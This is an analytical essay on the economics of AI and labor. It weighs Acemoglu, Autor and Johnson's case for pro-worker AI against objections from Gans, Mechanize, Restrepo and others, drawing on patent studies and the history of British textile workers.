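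Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also blame ideology. They argue that AI researchers have always prized machines that can outthink people, and that their highest goal is now artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities. Researchers who gain prestige from matching human performance might well neglect tools that help people. But Acemoglu acknowledges in *Distorted Innovation* that it is hard to tell a fad from a promising line of research.

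The three authors rely on anecdotal evidence that AI investment favors automation. They also consider another explanation, that companies expect AGI soon and see little point in building tools it would make obsolete. They doubt that this fully explains the preference for automation, partly because they think AGI is distant. The rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete makes it harder to assume that AGI is distant.

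### What counts as pro-worker AI

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five categories of technology. An electric cable stripper augments labor by speeding up what electricians already do, and a better cable stripper augments capital. A robot that installs cable is automation. A pulse oximeter is "expertise-leveling" because it lets a medical technician take a reading that once required a blood draw, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse. Fiber-optic cabling creates new tasks because somebody has to learn to plan and install it.

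Only technology that creates new tasks counts as unambiguously pro-worker. Tools that speed up existing work may lower its price so much that wages fall. Expertise-leveling tools help newcomers but expose experienced workers to competition. New tasks require expertise that few people have yet, so there are hardly any incumbents to hurt. "Unambiguously" seems too strong, though, because in Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model each new task makes an old one obsolete.

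Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give the real example of a tool that Schneider Electric built for electricians and engineers. Engineers used to review sensor data from factories, write maintenance reports and translate them for clients. A language model now drafts and translates the reports, and engineers correct them. Engineers reportedly finish reports in half the time. The economists expect the tool to raise demand for these workers because it also helps them take on harder problems, but they have no wage data. Halving the time for a report is labor augmentation by their definition, so the case for calling the tool pro-worker depends on it helping workers take on harder problems.

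They propose nine policy directions. The table matches six of these to the failures they might address. It includes one failure not yet discussed, which is that companies train AI on people's expertise without paying for it.

| Possible failure | Evidence | Policy direction |
|---|---|---|
| Wages above workers' next best option | Estimates for 1980–2016 | Looser occupational licensing, in part |
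| Lighter taxes on machines | Measured tax rates, modeled effects | Equal taxes on labor, equipment and software |
| Path dependence and ideology | Patents for the first, assertion for the second | Research grants and prize competitions |
| Business models and concentration | Assertion | Antitrust enforcement |
| Unpaid use of expertise | Examples | Stronger rights over one's work and expertise |

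The other three are using public spending on health care and education to encourage pro-worker tools, building AI expertise in government, and giving workers more say. Giving workers more say could backfire, because if it raises wages further above what they could earn elsewhere, firms will have more reason to automate.

### Gans's objections

The economist Joshua Gans argues that the definition contains a paradox. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people expertise can lower its price. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's best reply is that demand can grow as well. They imagine an AI tool that trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with almost no incumbents. They accept that those mechanics will eventually face competition from the next group of trainees. Their reply therefore holds only as long as demand grows faster than the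 supply of trained people.

Gans also points out that universal education levels expertise. Literacy earned people more when few could read, yet nobody considers mass schooling bad for workers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson can answer that they call expertise-leveling technologies ambiguous, not undesirable, and that they want looser licensing so that more people can use them. With this answer they don't have to oppose education, but it makes "pro-worker" a poor guide to what governments should support.

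His third objection is that nobody can reliably predict a technology's effects. An AI teaching assistant might make skilled teachers more valuable, or it might let less skilled people do their jobs. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson largely concede this. They compare an AI assistant that coaches custodial workers with the app that Amazon uses to manage delivery drivers, and guess that the main difference is what the employer wants from the tool. Their best defense is that equal taxes and antitrust enforcement, unlike grants and public purchasing, don't require officials to predict which tools will help.

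Gans's last objection is that the policies don't follow from an identified market failure. This is too harsh on the tax proposal and on the proposal to pay people for their expertise, which clearly lacks a price, but it is fair for several of the others. Public purchasing needs less justification, since governments already pay for 43 percent of American health spending and 92 percent of school spending, and any large customer can ask for the products it wants.

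Gans has also argued, with Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb, that automating one worker's task can augment another worker. In ride-hailing, for example, software replaced taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets, which let almost anyone with a car compete with them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson report that the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by at least 60 percent between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. This hurt experienced drivers, but many newcomers chose the work over their alternatives. A policy against automation could have protected the experienced drivers but harmed the newcomers. Driverless cars, however, can replace both groups.

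### Steering technology or redistributing income

Another objection is that governments should let companies maximize output and then redistribute the gains. If redistribution cost nothing, this would be a strong objection, because higher output could leave everyone better off. But it doesn't apply to the argument about rents, in which excessive automation reduces output.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz answer that redistribution does have costs, so it can be worth steering toward technology that leaves less to redistribute. Suppose one technology would give $100 to the owners of capital and another would give $80 to workers. If taxes and transfers waste 30 cents of each dollar, redistributing the whole $100 gives workers only $70, so a government that wants to help them should prefer the second technology. If the waste is only 10 cents, workers get $90 and the first is better. *Distorted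 Innovation* can account for this by counting higher incomes for people whom society would otherwise support as a benefit that inventors ignore.

Steering has drawbacks too, including the risk that officials choose badly. Its advantage over redistribution depends on how much output society gives up. If the first technology produced $200 instead of $100, redistribution would give workers $140 even with 30 percent waste. The case for redistribution gets stronger as AI becomes more productive at replacing people, as long as the owners of AI can't block it.

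## Whether policy can change the direction of AI

A government can steer technology only if inventors respond to the incentives it changes. Acemoglu found that countries with aging workforces shift toward automation patents, which is one sign that inventors do respond, though the best-known test comes from medicine.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the American baby boom as a natural experiment. Most types of drug sell mainly to people of certain ages, so as a large generation grows older, some drug markets expand and others shrink. These changes result from births decades earlier, so the new drugs are unlikely to have caused them. Acemoglu and Linn found that when the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1 percent, the number of new drugs of that type, including generics, rose by 4 to 6 percent. Pierre Dubois and colleagues (2015), in *Market Size and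 Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response, estimating that 1 percent more expected revenue led to only 0.23 percent more drugs with a new active ingredient. The two studies count different things, but the size of the effect is uncertain even in an industry that economists have studied closely.

The drug results probably carry over to AI applications better than to the models themselves. A company can't easily turn a heart drug into an arthritis drug, but an AI developer can sell the same language model to a school that wants to help its teachers and to an insurer that wants fewer clerks. A bigger market for teaching tools should bring more teaching tools, but the underlying model would still be just as capable of replacing people.

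Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous, Morten Olsen and colleagues (2020) studied automation directly in *Automating Labor*. They searched the text of machinery patents for words that indicate automation, then estimated the labor costs of each inventing firm's customers from wages in the countries where the firm had patented. A 1 percent rise in low-skill wages led to about 2 to 5 percent more automation patents. After Germany's Hartz reforms of the early 2000s held wages down, foreign firms more exposed to the German market produced relatively fewer automation patents.

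If a cut in payroll taxes made low-skill labor 5 percent cheaper everywhere an inventor sells, automation patents would fall by about 10 to 23 percent, which is a large response. A single country's tax cut would do less, since inventors sell abroad. The result is also hard to apply to AI. Higher wages for skilled workers tended to reduce automation patents, presumably because skilled people run the machines. AI takes over some of the work of skilled people, so their high pay may well encourage automation instead. The study covers machinery, so it doesn't show whether this happens with AI.

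Clean energy is the closest precedent for deliberately steering technology. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Philippe Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous and colleagues compared patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars with patents for combustion engines. Firms whose markets had 10 percent higher fuel prices, taxes included, produced about 10 percent more clean patents and about 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Firms also tended to keep working on the technology they had worked on before. In a simulation, fuel prices had to rise by about 40 percent for clean technology to overtake dirty technology within 15 years.

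Two differences make AI harder to steer than cars. A government can measure the carbon in a liter of fuel and tax it, but nobody can measure how much displacement a query to a language model causes. Also, an electric car does roughly the same job for its driver as a gasoline car, whereas an employer who buys a tool that assists workers gives up the saving from replacing them, which a subsidy would have to make up for.

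### Power and the handloom weavers

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue that power matters as well as market incentives. In their account, higher productivity reaches workers only if the technology makes additional workers worth more to employers and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. A factory that replaces half its staff with machines has higher output per worker, but that gives it no reason to hire anyone or raise pay. Acemoglu and Johnson add that people with power choose which technologies to develop, often in the sincere belief that their vision will benefit everyone.

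They think both conditions held in the decades after the Second World War. Acemoglu told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that growing companies needed more workers to make more cars and refrigerators, while unions and democratic governments kept the companies from coercing or cheating those workers.

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) examine the opposite case in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, a paper on the British cotton industry. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor, then changed his mind in 1821. The historian E. P. Thompson later described how factories affected the people who had to work in them, including through close supervision and the loss of control over their own time.

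Machines took over spinning first. Cheap yarn created more work for weavers, who still used handlooms at home, and by 1820 Britain had about 240,000 of them in cotton. This fits the first condition, since automating one task raised the demand for people in the next. But weavers' weekly pay peaked around 1805 and fell by more than half over the next 15 years. Parliament had banned unions in 1799 and 1800, and in 1808 it rejected a minimum wage for weavers. Power looms then replaced most handloom weavers. Britain had roughly 100,000 power looms by 1833 and 250,000 by 1850, when only about 40,000 handloom weavers remained.

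Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,000 in 1820, too few to explain most of the early collapse in weavers' pay. Plain weaving was easy to learn, so newcomers crowded into the trade, and the Napoleonic Wars disrupted exports. The collapse is therefore better evidence about bargaining power than about automation, though even unions might have struggled to keep wages up in a trade that almost anyone could enter.

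The weavers' case also doesn't show that another kind of loom was available. The spinning industry is better evidence that the powerful choose the technology. After strikes in the 1820s, mill owners asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a spinning machine that would free them from depending on skilled spinners, and he built one. But the owners did not fully control its effects. William Lazonick (1979), in *Industrial Relations and Technical Change*, explains that the spinners kept their place in the mills, partly because of their unions and partly because owners found them useful as supervisors.

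### Did the book give technology too little credit?

In *Book review*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith concludes that *Power and Progress* fails to show that innovation needs steering away from automation. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2024) defends the book in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon*, objecting that Smith pays too little attention to power and surveillance. In *The poverty of anti-tech thought*, Smith grants that surveillance is an important topic but denies that the book really focuses on it.

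In an article on August 17, 2026, *The Economist* raised the historical issue again and called Acemoglu "oddly unconvincing." It argued, among other things, that the book plays down how much technology has enriched ordinary people. Acemoglu replied in a letter that the magazine published on August 21. Il Post's *L'"Economist" contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026) reports that he called the article hostile, weak and in bad faith, and objected to its use of anonymous critics. *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt* (Yıldız, 2026) quotes him as saying that if this was the best the magazine could do against 33 years of work, its critique was the unconvincing one. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026) took his side but still found his proposals too vague.

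The complaint about anonymous critics is fair, but it doesn't answer the historical charge. Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) reports that British output per worker rose by 46 percent from 1780 to 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. *The Economist* therefore has a strong point about the long run, but Acemoglu and Johnson are right that workers gained little for about 60 years, longer than most working lives.

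The lesson for policy depends on why wages eventually caught up. Acemoglu and Johnson credit new tasks, such as those the railways created, along with unions and political reform. Allen argues that wages rose once investment caught up with the new technology, much as Caselli and Manning's theory would predict. Most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, when wages had already been rising for two decades, so political power is unlikely to have started the rise, though it may have helped sustain it.

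### Is full automation inevitable?

The historical argument depends on societies having had some choice about technology. The company Mechanize (2025) denies that they did in its essay *The future of AI is already written*. Mechanize builds simulated work environments for training AI agents and aims to automate all jobs, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its argument still deserves an answer.

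Mechanize points out in its essay that inventors often arrive at the same idea independently, and that civilizations in the Americas developed farming and cities without contact with Eurasia. It infers that physical constraints and economic incentives largely fix which technologies people develop, and in what order. It argues that a company that uses AI only to assist its staff will lose customers to one that does the same work without staff, and that a country that holds back will fall behind its rivals economically and perhaps militarily. On this view, people can speed up full automation or leave it to others, but they can't choose a different outcome.

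Steering AI toward helping workers is also technically difficult, because a developer who tries to build the best possible assistant may end up building a replacement. Each improvement to Schneider Electric's report-drafting tool leaves the engineers with less to correct, and eventually the company may not need them to read the reports at all. It's hard to see how to build a highly capable general model that can help with a job but can't do it.

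The best reply to Mechanize is that even if every society will eventually invent the same things, policy can still affect how soon they arrive, in what order, and how employers use them. The study of car patents found that fuel prices shift the mix of inventions. Countries with the same knowledge also use it very differently. France gets around two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. A defender of the essay could say that Germany had other sources of electricity, whereas nothing else offers the benefits of full automation. That is reasonable, and it suggests that policy could more easily delay full automation than prevent it. But a delay of ten or twenty years would matter a great deal to people now in the middle of their careers.

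The argument from competition also has little force against policies that raise output. If taxes favor machines over equally productive workers, removing the bias makes a country richer, so it doesn't put the country at a disadvantage to its rivals. The same is true of discouraging automation that destroys more in lost rents than it saves in costs. Competition is a serious obstacle only to policies that give up output to help workers, and those policies give up more output as AI improves. A small country also has little influence over what companies elsewhere invent, though it can influence which tools its employers adopt.

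Acemoglu answers the technical difficulty by arguing, in the essay that Huxiu translated, that human and artificial intelligence are different in kind. People reason from a few examples, learn by trial and error, and learn from one another, while AI finds patterns in enormous amounts of data. In his view, it makes more sense to combine the two than to force one to imitate the other. His example is a tool that predicts which students will have difficulty, so that the teacher can help them.

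This describes many useful tools well, but it holds only if the difference lasts. AI agents that complete a day or more of skilled software work must already be doing a fair amount of trial and error. Teaching may be safer because parents want a person in the classroom, which is not the reason Acemoglu gives.

### If AI can do every task

The strategy of creating new tasks works only while people keep an advantage in some of them. If AI has the advantage in a new task from the start, the task adds to output but doesn't raise the demand for labor.

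Pascual Restrepo (2025) works through this case in *We Won't Be Missed*, which assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which the economy could grow without. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but their pay settles at the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. If replacing an hour of someone's work uses computing power that could earn $20 elsewhere, no employer has a reason to pay that person more than $20 for that hour.

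Wages in this world stop keeping pace with the economy, though they need not fall to zero. Suppose workers and computers each produce half of output, and computing power then grows to 99 times its original level while wages stay where they are. The economy becomes 50 times as large, and labor's share of it falls from 50 percent to 1 percent.

The result depends on AI being able to do everything that growth requires. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has lasted at least 200 years. In their model, tasks that are essential but hard to improve limit growth and take a rising share of spending. Even if AI can do almost every essential task, labor could keep a large share of national income as long as a few of these hard-to-improve tasks still need people, though only some workers might be able to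 do them.

Steering research toward new tasks would be pointless in Restrepo's limit case, though it could help during the transition. Governments could reserve some jobs for people by law, such as judging criminal trials. But wherever AI could do the job as well for less, taxpayers or customers would cover the extra cost, so the law would be a form of redistribution. Some customers will also pay more for a human musician or nurse, and that preference could survive any advance in AI. Otherwise, most people's incomes would depend on who owns the computing power and how governments tax it.

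### Who would decide

Somebody has to choose what to encourage before that limit is reached, and Acemoglu thinks citizens should have a say. In Democracy Paradox's *Daron Acemoglu on Technology and the Struggle for Shared Prosperity* (2023), he said that having geniuses design machines to make better decisions for everyone else is "fundamentally anti-democratic." He returned to the subject in October 2026 in a series of questions on Twitter, which Gans (2026) collected with his own replies in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*.

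Acemoglu argues that if AI will change jobs, politics and daily life as much as its developers predict, a democratic society can't leave its direction to experts. He lists four reasons people give for doing so: polarization has weakened democratic decision-making, most citizens don't understand AI well enough, competition already disciplines the companies, and the companies' leaders are ethical. He rejects much of this. On polarization, for example, he replies that big decisions sometimes bring societies together.

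Gans agrees with part of the diagnosis. He points out that a person always chooses a machine learning system's objective, and that people who rate a model's answers during training impose their own judgment on it. This supports the claim that AI's direction is a choice, at least for the people who train it.

Acemoglu and Gans disagree about restrictions. Acemoglu worries that AI systems trained to chase imperfect targets will do harm, and he wants to confine them to safe domains. His proposal concerns safety, not jobs, but Gans's objection applies to both. Gans calls such restrictions "anti-experimentation" because they slow discovery and leave experiments to a few. He thinks few people would be using AI today if governments had restricted it this way from the start, and he would rather deal with harms as they appear. A writer at Reason goes further and argues that if a technology's effects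 are unforeseeable, regulators cannot manage them.

Experimentation matters especially for the labor argument because nobody can list in advance the new tasks that AI will create. Companies and workers find them by trying things. But dealing with harms afterward works less well for people who lose a career, and Britain took decades to spread the gains from its textile machines.

Acemoglu's own theory raises a further problem for democratic control. If the powerful choose the technology, as *Power and Progress* claims, they will presumably resist handing that choice to others. Acemoglu's 2026 book *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* relies on public deliberation to build support for sharing prosperity. Wang Yilin (2026), in *工人阶级自由主义* ("Working-Class Liberalism"), a review in the Chinese magazine *Dushu*, calls this politically unworkable. Wang argues that workers won their past gains through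 struggle and bargaining power, which have weakened since the 1980s, and that deliberation among unequal parties won't restore them.

Taxing labor and machines equally may be the easiest of Acemoglu's proposals to defend against both Gans and Wang. It would leave companies free to experiment, and it would need no new form of democracy because legislatures already set tax rates. It would still need a majority willing to vote against the businesses that benefit from current rates.
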